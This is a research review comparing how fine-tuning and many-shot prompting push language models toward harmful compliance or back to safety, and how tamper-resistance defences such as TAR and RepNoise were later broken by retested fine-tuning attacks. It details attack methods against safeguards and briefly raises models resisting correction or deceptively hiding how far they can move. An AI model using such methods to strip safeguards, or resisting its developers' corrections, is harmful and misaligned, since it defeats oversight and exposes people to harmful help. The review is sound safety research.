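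Comparing one refusal with a hundred harmful examples makes safety look somewhat easier to restore than it is. An attacker may need far fewer than a hundred, since ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also searched 256 refusals for the one that best restored the original model's predictions on harmful requests without harming its ordinary performance, but they didn't search for the most damaging harmful example. Still, the search seems to have mattered little. In a Llama-2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, each of 11 refusals on specific subjects, used alone, lowered the rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and each of three broader refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less.

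The order of training probably matters more. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with 23.0% of harmful requests. Training on one refusal after the harmful examples therefore seems to restore more safety than mixing in a hundred, although the two results come from different models. This is probably because the harmful examples no longer push the weights toward compliance while the model learns to refuse. An attacker who trains the model last has the same advantage.

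### Restoring safety is not the same as teaching it

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the speed of the repair by the shape of the refusal's gradient. Just 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. These directions also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over all 256 refusals, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Training on different refusals therefore changes the weights in much the same way, so one refusal can substitute for many. Moving a harmful model's weights along only 20 of these directions was enough to restore its safety.

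Some of this concentration would appear with any short text, because the gradient for each part of the network is a sum of one simple term per token. The overlap between refusals is stronger evidence that safety depends on a narrow part of the network. The researchers also report that the main directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful examples. If so, removing safety and restoring it move the model along the same few directions in opposite ways, and neither is obviously easier.

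They also prove that the number of training steps doesn't depend on the size of the model. It grows in proportion to

r × (ℓ/μ) × ln(starting excess loss / target excess loss)

where r is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly, ℓ is the sharpest curvature and μ describes how steeply the loss falls toward its minimum. For example, cutting the excess loss to a ten-thousandth takes only twice as many steps as cutting it to a hundredth. Nothing in the proof is specific to safety, so it would apply equally to harmful examples whose loss had the same shape. It also concerns the loss on the training example, and doesn't explain why a model that has learned one refusal goes on to refuse hundreds of other requests.

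The most likely reason is that these models had already learned to refuse. Each one returned to roughly its own earlier level. Across every type of harmful and harmless fine-tuning in the study, the repaired Mistral model complied with 15.5% to 22.8% of harmful requests and the repaired Qwen model with 9.1% to 11.6%, while the Llama model always returned to 0%. These differences would be unlikely to persist if the single refusal had taught the models safety from scratch. A model that had never learned to refuse might need far more than one example.

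### Repairing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on 200 benign samples fully suppressed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. The insecure code dataset had 6,000 programming requests, so the repair took about a thirtieth as many examples. The benign data did not have to be about alignment.

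The quick repair is further evidence against the Waluigi argument, which implies that undoing the effect of bad examples would take far more good ones. But this was one of the milder cases, since insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o less than bad advice on subjects such as health did. It may also take far fewer than the 6,000 requests to cause the misalignment.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned the repaired model again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice, using risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 questions. In other runs, they started with the safe advice. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight open-ended questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

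A model repaired with safe examples became misaligned again after a second round of risky advice, once the researchers had matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. In their first experiment, the safe answers were much longer. Risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had little effect, so the repair seemed to have made the model resistant.

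It is less clear whether realignment was still fast once the lengths matched. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. The results section instead describes the loss of resistance, and still reports that the model realigned soon after the data changed. The figure of 40 examples comes from the data with unmatched lengths, and 40 long answers contain more training text than 40 short ones, so it shouldn't count for much as a measure of how easy realignment is.

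Rao and colleagues also found that the gradient norm, or the overall size of the gradient, was lower during the safe phase than during the risky phases. They suggest that the model resists misalignment and needs only weak updates to become safe again, which is the opposite of what we would expect if harm were its default. But the model had been safety-trained, so safe advice was probably closer to what it would have written anyway. Longer answers can also lower the norm, because the loss averages over more tokens.

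We can't conclude much about refusals from these results. The researchers saw no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test made up of harmful requests. The model had started to answer ordinary questions harmfully, but it hadn't become much more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Rebound in both directions

Huang and colleagues avoided earlier safety training by starting from base models, which they first trained briefly on ordinary instructions. Their theory describes how S, the probability of a safe answer, changes during fine-tuning. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect the model's scores for the others. The change in S is then

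change in S = η × S × (1 − S) × (D + R)

D = Σ p(i) × (a(i) − b(i))

R = (1 − S) × Σ b(i)² − S × Σ a(i)²

Here η is the learning rate and p(i) is how often answer i appears in the training data. The model gives answer i with probability a(i) when it answers safely and b(i) when it answers harmfully. Huang and colleagues call D the driving force, which comes from the data, and R the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current behaviour. The factor S × (1 − S) converts a small change in log-odds into a change in the rate itself, so the log-odds change in proportion to D + R.

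The sum of squares measures how uniform the answers are. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, always with the same refusal, and has ten equally likely harmful answers. The rebound force is then 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89, a strong push toward harm. With ten equally likely refusals instead of one, the force shrinks to −0.08. If the model instead answers harmfully 90% of the time, always with the same answer, and has ten equally likely refusals, the force is +0.89, an equally strong push toward safety.

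The equation therefore has no built-in preference for harm, but it can produce one. If the training data favour neither kind of answer, D is zero, and S drifts toward the point where the two parts of R cancel:

S = Σ b(i)² / (Σ a(i)² + Σ b(i)²)

With one refusal and ten harmful answers, that point is about 9%, as long as the mix of answers within each kind stays the same. Real refusals repeat a few stock phrases, while harmful answers vary with the request. This could give harm a real advantage, which developers could reduce by training on more varied refusals. The full theory also includes how training on one token affects predictions for others. Measuring this in a large model is impractical, so the experiments test only the theory's general predictions.

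In those experiments, each training stage used 8,192 examples. Some models learned safe answers and then unsafe ones, and others learned harmful advice and then correct advice. Both groups quickly returned to their baseline, and a few training steps removed most of the misalignment. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, whichever came first. We can't tell from this whether safety or misalignment disappears faster, because the two runs used different data, learning rates and tests. But the results contradict the idea that only safe behaviour is unstable, and they fit elasticity, provided that the pretrained state is neither very safe nor malicious.

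Huang and colleagues then trained the models a third time, on the same kind of data as in the first stage. They started from checkpoints where the second stage had returned behaviour to the base model's level (to within half a percentage point for safety). The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour, whether it was giving safe answers or harmful advice. The researchers call this effect rehearsal priming.

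After the second stage of training, the models' predictions still showed a trace of the first, though their behaviour did not. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the base model gave the tokens of the safe training answers an average probability of about 25% (a geometric mean). After 1,024 steps of safe training and enough unsafe training to cancel its effect on behaviour, that probability was still about 35%. When harmful advice came first and correct advice second, the probability of the harmful answers was about 12%, compared with 10% in the base model. Some of the difference may reflect familiarity with the style of the answers, but there would have been no difference if the models had simply returned to their pretrained state.

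Rehearsal priming explains the one-refusal repair well, because the assistants in that study had extensive safety training before it was undone. It could also help explain why attacks are so fast. A base model that complied with harmful requests before safety training has, in a sense, already practised compliance, so harmful fine-tuning brings back an earlier behaviour. On this reading, learning a behaviour for the first time is the slow step, and most experiments measure only how quickly a model returns to one.

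### Repeated attack and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. The rounds did not get faster and faster, although they should have if history makes each return easier. In the harmful stages, they trained the model to prefer a harmful answer over a refusal on 390 dangerous questions, and they measured harmful compliance on 1,900 other questions.

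In one version of the experiment, the realignment stages used the same 390 questions with the preferences swapped, so that the model learned to prefer the refusals. This version matched the data for the two directions more closely than the other studies do, but the process still wasn't reversible. Over successive rounds, the harmful stages left the model less harmful than earlier harmful stages had, and the safe stages left it less safe than earlier safe stages had, until both levels stabilised. Since training became less effective in both directions, these results aren't evidence that pushing a model toward harm is easier.

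The pattern depended on the realignment data. A set of 950 examples from a public safety dataset worked well, with the same gradual narrowing. A set of 500 from another public dataset lowered harmful compliance only from 74% to 63% in the first round, and in later rounds compliance stayed at about 77% whatever the researchers did. The 390 swapped pairs restored safety much better in the same model, so the result from the 500 examples alone would make safety seem harder to restore than it is.

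The narrowing doesn't necessarily contradict rehearsal priming. Huang and colleagues measured how fast a model relearns from a matched starting point, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues measured where it ended up after a fixed amount of training. A model could start to relearn quickly and still not get as far as before. The cycles also modestly reduced general ability, so accumulated damage may explain part of the narrowing.

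The best training method also depended on the direction. The study compared six methods on four assistants, whose harmful compliance initially averaged 28.8%. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) was the most effective for misalignment, raising the average to 75.4%. It trains a model to imitate the preferred answer as well as to favour it over the rejected one. Direct preference optimization, which only trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one, raised the average to 41.6%. It was generally the strongest method for realignment, though it somewhat reduced the Llama model's general ability.

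The researchers call this an asymmetry between attack and defence, but it may come from the data. Their harmful training set contrasted specific harmful answers with near-identical refusals, which gives an imitation-based method a clear target. The public safety datasets contain more varied answers, and the preferred one is sometimes only less harmful than the other. Determining whether the asymmetry comes from the direction or the data would require comparing all six methods on the swapped pairs.

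The assistant Gemma-2-9B initially complied with only 2.2% of the harmful questions, and most methods failed to misalign it. When the researchers then applied realignment methods to the versions that had stayed safe, some made them more harmful. These versions had so little room to become safer that they were more likely to get worse than better.

### What a fair comparison would need

The five studies differ in ways that affect how much each can show about the two directions.

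| Study | Starting models | Training toward harm | Training toward safety | Main obstacle to comparing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Safety-trained assistants | 100 harmful examples | One refusal | Unequal data, earlier safety training |
| Wang and colleagues | Safety-trained GPT-4o | Insecure code, from 6,000 requests | 200 benign samples | Unequal data, earlier safety training |
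| Rao and colleagues | Safety-trained Qwen assistant | Risky financial advice | Safe advice on the same questions | Answer length, earlier safety training |
| Huang and colleagues | Base models | 8,192 examples | 8,192 examples | Different data and tests for safety and misalignment |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Safety-trained Llama assistant | 390 answer pairs | The same pairs, swapped | Earlier safety training |

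Together, these results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the pretraining view, in which every model falls back to harm and safety takes great effort to rebuild. They fit the shallow and narrow accounts well. Training on a refusal that is little more than an apology can restore the usual opening of hundreds of other refusals, and the gradients show that training on different refusals changes much the same part of the network. The speed of the repairs also supports the view that one-sided tests created much of the apparent asymmetry, since a harmful model can become much safer.

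But four of the five studies started from assistants that had already learned to refuse. These studies can't show whether safety is as easy to teach as harm, because their results may be due mostly to the earlier safety training. The remaining study used base models, but some of those may have learned to refuse from web text.

A fairer experiment would use one set of requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer of about the same length. It would start with one model that has had safety training and one that hasn't, preferably built from the same pretrained network. The researchers would first bring both models to the same intermediate rate of harmful compliance. They would then train one copy of each on the refusals and another on the harmful answers, with equal numbers of examples and weight updates, and record the change in log-odds during training. Some runs should use varied refusals,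 to measure how much of any difference arises because refusals are usually so similar. Testing the copies trained on refusals with harmless requests would show whether they had begun to refuse everything.

If pretraining favours harm, the copies trained toward harm should move faster whether or not the model had earlier safety training. If training history explains the asymmetry, the previously safety-trained model should learn the refusals much faster than the other model. If the asymmetry arises because refusals are so alike, harm's advantage should shrink when the refusals vary. If it comes from starting points and one-sided tests, the copies trained in opposite directions should move about equally far.

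## Does safety training change how strongly a model follows examples in its prompt?

Researchers can also compare the two directions by putting examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. At several points during safety training, they can prompt the model with harmful examples and measure how much its behavior changes. The training could protect the model by making harmful answers less likely before it sees any examples, or by reducing the effect of each example. The difference matters for long prompts, because if each example keeps its full effect, enough of them will still lead the model to give harmful answers.

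### Intercept and exponent

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, soon after developers had greatly lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models. Anthropic told other developers about the weakness before publishing and added defences to its own systems. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained different numbers of harmful examples.

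| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Rates near zero hide small changes, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to particular harmful answers. The negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many requests, followed a power law:

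L(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and a lower L means a harmful answer is more likely. C sets the level of L at one example, the exponent α sets how quickly L falls as n grows, and K is a floor that L never goes below. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C determines its height, which the researchers call the intercept, and α determines its slope.

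A hypothetical example shows why C and α matter differently. Suppose the harmful answer is a single word and K is zero. The probability of that answer is then roughly e^(−L), which reaches 50% when L falls to 0.69. This takes (C/0.69)^(1/α) examples.

| C | α | Probability with one example | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.8% | about 33 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.03% | about 133 |
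| 4 | 0.25 | 1.8% | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.8% | no number is enough |

Doubling C makes the model look more than fifty times safer in a test with one example, but four times as many examples as before still bring the probability of a harmful response to 50%. Halving the exponent doesn't change the one-example result, but reaching 50% then takes over 30 times as many examples. Raising the floor, K, would also give lasting protection. If K were 1, the probability could never exceed 37%.

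### What safety training moved

Anil and colleagues tracked these curves during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. They then trained models to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. In Anthropic's summary, this kind of training "merely delayed" the harmful answers.

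The base model behind Claude 2.0 also improved with more examples on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, following the same kind of law. This supports Millière's argument that harmful prompts exploit the general ability to learn from context. Larger models tended to have larger exponents, as expected if they learn better from examples, although on two ordinary tests a law with the same exponent for every model size fitted well.

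The rise in the intercept may overstate how much safer the models became. For long answers, L is summed over every token of one specific text, so a model that has learned to word its answers differently will give that text a lower probability even if it is just as likely to help. Reinforcement learning also made the harmless reference answers less likely, which the researchers attribute to this kind of change in wording. They found that a general shift in how evenly the model spreads its probabilities explained only a small part of the rise.

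After enough supervised training, adding more examples of harmless answers to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, whereas harmful examples kept their effect. This apparently strong asymmetry may exist only because the model already gave harmless answers, which left little room to make them more likely.

### Prior and knowledge

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from Bayes' rule. The reasoning resembles that of behaviour expectation bounds, but the researchers fitted their law to measured curves. With one harmful behaviour and one alternative, it amounts to

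odds of harmful behaviour = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (h/s)^(k × n)

probability of a harmful answer = w × h + (1 − w) × s

The prior ρ is the weight of the harmful behaviour before any examples. Its weight after n examples is w, which equals the odds of the harmful behaviour at that point divided by one plus those odds. A harmful answer has probability h under the harmful behaviour and s under the alternative. The efficiency k measures how much the model learns from each example.

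Suppose h is 0.5, s is 0.05 and k is 0.1. Every ten examples then multiply the odds by ten. A model with a prior of 1% reaches even odds after about 20 examples. If safety training cuts the prior to 0.01%, it takes about 40. Either way, the probability of a harmful answer eventually approaches 50%. Training that instead reduced h to 0.06 would keep the probability below 6%, however long the prompt is. The researchers describe this as changing the model's knowledge of a behaviour rather than its prior.

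To see whether fine-tuning changes the prior over sources or the knowledge of each source, they trained small networks on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on one. Modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply toward that source but left most of the knowledge of the other four intact. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimization altered the knowledge more, and even made text from the favoured source less likely.

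Arora and colleagues also compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant had a lower prior for answering harmful requests and for three undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples, the fitted weight of the harmful behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. The researchers conclude that this model's later training changed its prior but not its knowledge, perhaps because it was so small compared with pretraining.

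This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the conclusion depends on the Bayesian law being right. Across seven assistants with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law had an average error of 16.3%, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for the power law. Most of the differences between the laws were not statistically significant, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Because several formulas fit the curve about equally well, the fit can't establish how much of a change is due to the prior.

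Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the many-example results in Llama-3.1-8B and found S-shaped curves, in which behaviour changes slowly, then quickly around a probability of 50%, then levels off. A model can therefore look stable through dozens of examples while the evidence builds up. The researchers also applied their equation to a harmless task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. A model rarely swaps these labels without examples.

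### What this means for the five explanations

These findings fit the character view best, but they do not support its more pessimistic versions. If safety training made bad behaviour easier to elicit, as Wolf and colleagues conjectured and the Waluigi argument implies, the curves should have become steeper, but Anil and colleagues found the exponent largely unaffected.

The evidence partly supports the pretraining view. If the knowledge behind harmful answers survives safety training, the model can still be pushed to give them. But the repair with a single refusal suggests that the knowledge behind refusals also survives harmful fine-tuning, so this doesn't clearly make pushing toward harm easier than pushing away from it.

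A change in only the intercept means the model starts from a different point, which fits the headroom explanation. But the curves don't show whether the same model would respond equally well to examples of refusal.

The shallow account is consistent with all of this, because making the opening of a harmful answer less likely would raise the intercept. We can't use the curves to test the view that safety depends on a narrow part of the network, because they measure only a model's outputs.

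### Training that flattened the slope

Later work suggests that the exponent can change after all. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some showed an appropriate answer after many harmful ones, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities. They combined this with input sanitization, which removes the markers between user and assistant turns before a prompt reaches the model.

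The table shows the share of appropriate answers with the longest prompts (48 examples in most tests), averaged over two judges. It also shows the slope of the curve under each defence. A negative slope means that more examples made a harmful answer more likely.

| Test set | Appropriate answers, before / after fine-tuning | Slope, sanitization only | Slope, fine-tuning only | Slope, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
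| Harmful requests, same source as training data | 55% / 98% | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% / 99% | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78.5% / 96% | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | 3.5% / 98.5% | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With both defences, the slope was no longer negative on three of the four sets. On the fourth, it was still negative but flatter than with sanitization alone. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers to requests in that set would start to appear at around 256 examples, which is about four times as much text as this model could take in. The combined defences may therefore only delay harmful answers on that set for longer.

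Fine-tuning had a small but measurable downside. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before, learned a new task from examples just as well, and scored 7.73 instead of 7.85 on a conversation test, a difference that could be chance. But when judges compared its replies in long ordinary conversations with the original model's, they preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. Its replies were just as acceptable when judged one at a time, but it had lost some of the explanatory style that people associate with assistants.

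Ackerman and Panickssery think their training flattened the slope, when the earlier attempt didn't, because they included prompts with altered turn markers. Without those prompts, the protection did not extend beyond the training set. The length of the training prompts may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful answers, or 65 insults, and tested on no more than 48. They never tested a longer series than the model had trained on, so the slope might not stay flat much beyond that length. They also tested only one fairly small model.

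Even so, the model kept learning from harmless examples while largely ignoring harmful ones. Millière's argument left open whether a developer can weaken a model's response to harmful examples without weakening its response to harmless ones, and this result shows that it is possible, at least over these lengths.

### Mixing harmless examples with harmful ones

If examples of compliance simply taught a model to comply, harmless ones would work too. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by mixing harmful answers with helpful answers to ordinary requests, using up to 128 examples in all. They then asked four models 1,404 harmful questions, twice each with different examples, and counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance. To separate the two kinds of example, they fitted

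log-odds of compliance = b₀ + b₁ × ln(harmful + 1) + b₂ × ln(harmless + 1)

The coefficient b₂ measures the effect of harmless examples when the number of harmful ones stays the same. The last column below applies it to a model that complies half the time before 63 harmless examples are added to its prompt.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | b₂ | 50% compliance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 32% |
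| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 30% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 53% |

Harmless examples made Llama and Gemma safer, even though none of the examples showed a refusal. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama's compliance was 10.5 percentage points below its rate with no examples. It was 7 points above that rate with 32 of each, and 17 points above with 48 harmful and 16 harmless. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers evoke the helpful and harmless assistant these models usually play, as the character view would predict. The trends were similar for harmless requests that sounded dangerous and for harmless rewrites of the harmful ones.

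GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to either kind of example, and its compliance stayed low throughout. Dai and Patel guess that its developer trained it to resist long series of harmful examples. The weakness that Anil and colleagues found in every model they tested in 2024 is not equally strong in newer ones.

The study also compared versions of OLMo saved at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, with a b₂ of +0.092. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimization and didn't return after reinforcement learning. Preference training therefore changed how this model responds to examples as well as its tendency before seeing any. That fits the toy experiments by Arora and colleagues, in which preference optimization altered more than the prior. But the result covers one model family, and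 the published coefficients for these stages are only for harmless examples, so we can't tell whether the response to harmful ones weakened too.

The order of the examples also mattered. Gemma's compliance ranged from about 22% to 51% depending only on how the researchers arranged the same mix of 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples. In the simple Bayesian law, the order of independent examples makes no difference, so it leaves out something important about how models read a prompt.

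### The test that is missing

Nobody seems to have published the reverse experiment, which would take a model that readily answers harmful requests, add more and more refusals to its prompt, and measure how quickly it becomes safe, so there is no exponent for safety to compare with the exponent for harm. The Bayesian law would apply in both directions, and refusals might work faster because they are so similar to one another.

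One test by Anil and colleagues comes close, but it puts both kinds of example in the same prompt. They placed refusals at the start of a prompt containing 205 harmful examples, and harmful compliance in the deception category fell only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. In log-odds, the warnings had about 15 times the effect of the refusals. This shows that a push toward safety can be very strong even against hundreds of harmful examples. It doesn't show that refusals are weak evidence, because the refusals and harmful examples differed greatly in both number and position.

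The closest thing to a true reversal is an experiment by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on advice that was acceptable in its own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex, and the models began to give discriminatory advice about people. On questions of gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Putting good answers to similar questions in the prompt substantially reduced the problem without further training. However, these models had given good answers before the fine-tuning, and their misalignment was confined to narrow subjects. The examples were also good advice rather than refusals, so the experiment doesn't show what a hundred refusals would do to a model that helps with harmful requests of every kind.

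## Can training make safe behaviour the harder state to leave?

Fine-tuning can quickly make an ordinary assistant harmful, and it can restore the assistant's refusals just as quickly. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can make the people who download the model restore its refusals. Researchers have therefore tried to make models that are hard to corrupt but still easy to improve.

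### Control that works in only one direction

Domenic Rosati's undated research proposal, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, calls this goal asymmetric control. A technique is symmetric if people can use it equally well to align or unalign a model, and asymmetric if it works only for alignment. Existing methods of steering and editing models appeared to be symmetric. The main benchmark for editing facts judged a method by how much less truthful it could make a model. Rosati was unsure whether asymmetric control was possible, and thought that firm evidence against it would also be useful.

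The proposal also warns that a model able to resist bad changes might resist good ones too. Suppose a developer trains a model so that its refusals are hard to remove, then finds that it won't answer doctors' questions about overdoses. If the model resists every change to its refusals, the developer can't correct the mistake.

Rosati gives three replies. First, the project looks only for methods that can't block changes toward alignment. Second, a method that blocked both kinds of change would leave good and bad actors equally matched, as they are now. Third, resistance in a program that predicts text seems very different from resistance in an agent.

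The first reply states the aim but doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. Blocking only bad changes requires someone to decide in advance which changes are bad, and the developer in the example got that wrong. The second is right about the balance between the two sides, but both would lose the ability to fix the model. The third has weakened the most over time, because developers now build agents out of the same language models. Rosati adds that control could look asymmetric when it isn't, either because the tests missed some situations or because a deceptive model was hiding how far it could still move.

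In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues turned a similar goal into four testable conditions. A defended model should take as many training steps as possible to become harmful. It should also keep its useful abilities, withstand harmful examples that the defence didn't include, and learn harmless tasks as easily as before. The last condition only partly addresses the worry about correction, because a model that can still learn to summarise documents may not be able to learn a better rule about what to refuse.

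The defence also has to be in the weights before anyone downloads them. This rules out methods that work only if the person fine-tuning the model cooperates, such as training only on examples with moderate gradients, as Bach and colleagues recommend. With that method, Qwen3-4B complied with 6.0% of harmful requests after four consecutive fine-tuning tasks, compared with 16.6% without it.

### Training against a simulated attacker

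One way to build in resistance is to attack the model during its own training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard and then run two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how unsafe the result is and changes the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. The researchers call the method TAR, and it minimises

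λ₁ × average of S(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × G(θ)

Here θ denotes the original weights and attack(θ) the weights after a simulated attack. S is low when the attacked model is still safe, and G is low when the original model keeps its general abilities. The two λs set the relative importance of S and G.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the result of 64 training steps may not be feasible. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 0.30 to 0.35, and reducing the weight from there would lower S. The outer loop then lowers the original weight of 0.30, assuming the next attack will again add 0.05. A real attacker's training may shift the weights differently, and in tests TAR's protection varied when an attack used methods or settings unlike the simulated ones.

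The choice of S also matters. When S rewarded a high prediction error for the attacker, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell. When S instead rewarded predictions that spread probability evenly over many tokens, the defence eventually held through all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR mainly to suppress knowledge. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, multiple-choice questions that measure expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The results after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, which ran for 500 steps by default.

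| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack | General knowledge, without / with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

On these figures, TAR kept the model's score close to chance where the other methods failed, though its general knowledge score fell by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five kinds of attack, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary assistant. Its score on a conversation test also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

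### Turning harmful representations into noise

Representation noising, or RepNoise, doesn't simulate an attacker. It tries to remove the information that an attacker's training would build on. Rosati and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representation of harmful text intact and merely routes around it. Their method minimises

L = L(harmless) + α × L(noise) − β × L(harmful)

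The first term is the model's prediction error on harmless text, which training keeps low to preserve the model's abilities. The last term has a minus sign, so training raises the error on harmful text. The middle term measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise at each layer, and training reduces that distance. Without it, a model can become bad at writing harmful text while its activations still contain most of the information needed to write it.

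The justification for this is a theorem about how likely fine-tuning is to move a model from one set of weights to another. In the theorem's simplified setting, harmful weights are hardest to reach when the activations reveal as little as possible about the harmful input. If the activations were pure noise, the later layers would receive no information about that input.

The table shows their original results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and the table includes only the lowest and highest rates.

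| Model | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 / 10,000 examples | Highest rate, 1,000 / 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| With 10,000 more refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| With RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.12 |

The middle row shows that more of the usual safety training gave no protection. In the mildest attack, the model with extra refusals became more harmful than the ordinary one (0.75 compared with 0.47). This resembles the rebound experiments by Ji and colleagues, in which models with more positive training fell faster when negative training began.

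A second test gives some reason for caution about RepNoise, which had seemed to solve the problem almost completely. Training on 351 toxic texts raised the ordinary assistant's toxicity from 0.24 to as much as 0.74, but the same training lowered the RepNoise model's toxicity from 0.17 to between 0 and 0.07. This drop may mean that the RepNoise model had stopped writing normal sentences.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

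Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both defences using the released models and the original code and settings. The original RepNoise test had no randomness, so it gave the same result every time. When they shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the three learning rates left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2.

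They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biosecurity model, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original results all fell within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their tests accurately. But an attacker can repeat the training and keep the most harmful model.

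The retests also suggest why TAR had seemed to work. An attacker's first training steps produced very large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. These gradients look like the same early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid by changing S. When training stayed stable, most of the protection disappeared.

An earlier version of the TAR model had a simpler weakness. Without any fine-tuning, its score on the biosecurity questions rose from about 25% in the standard format to more than 45% in the model's usual chat format. Its developers found biology text in the data meant to preserve general abilities and released a second version without that text. The second version passed the chat test, but it often answered basic questions, such as what microbiology is, with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% before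 TAR. Suppressing one kind of knowledge also weakened its other refusals, and it complied with 18.8% of general harmful requests, up from 4.3%.

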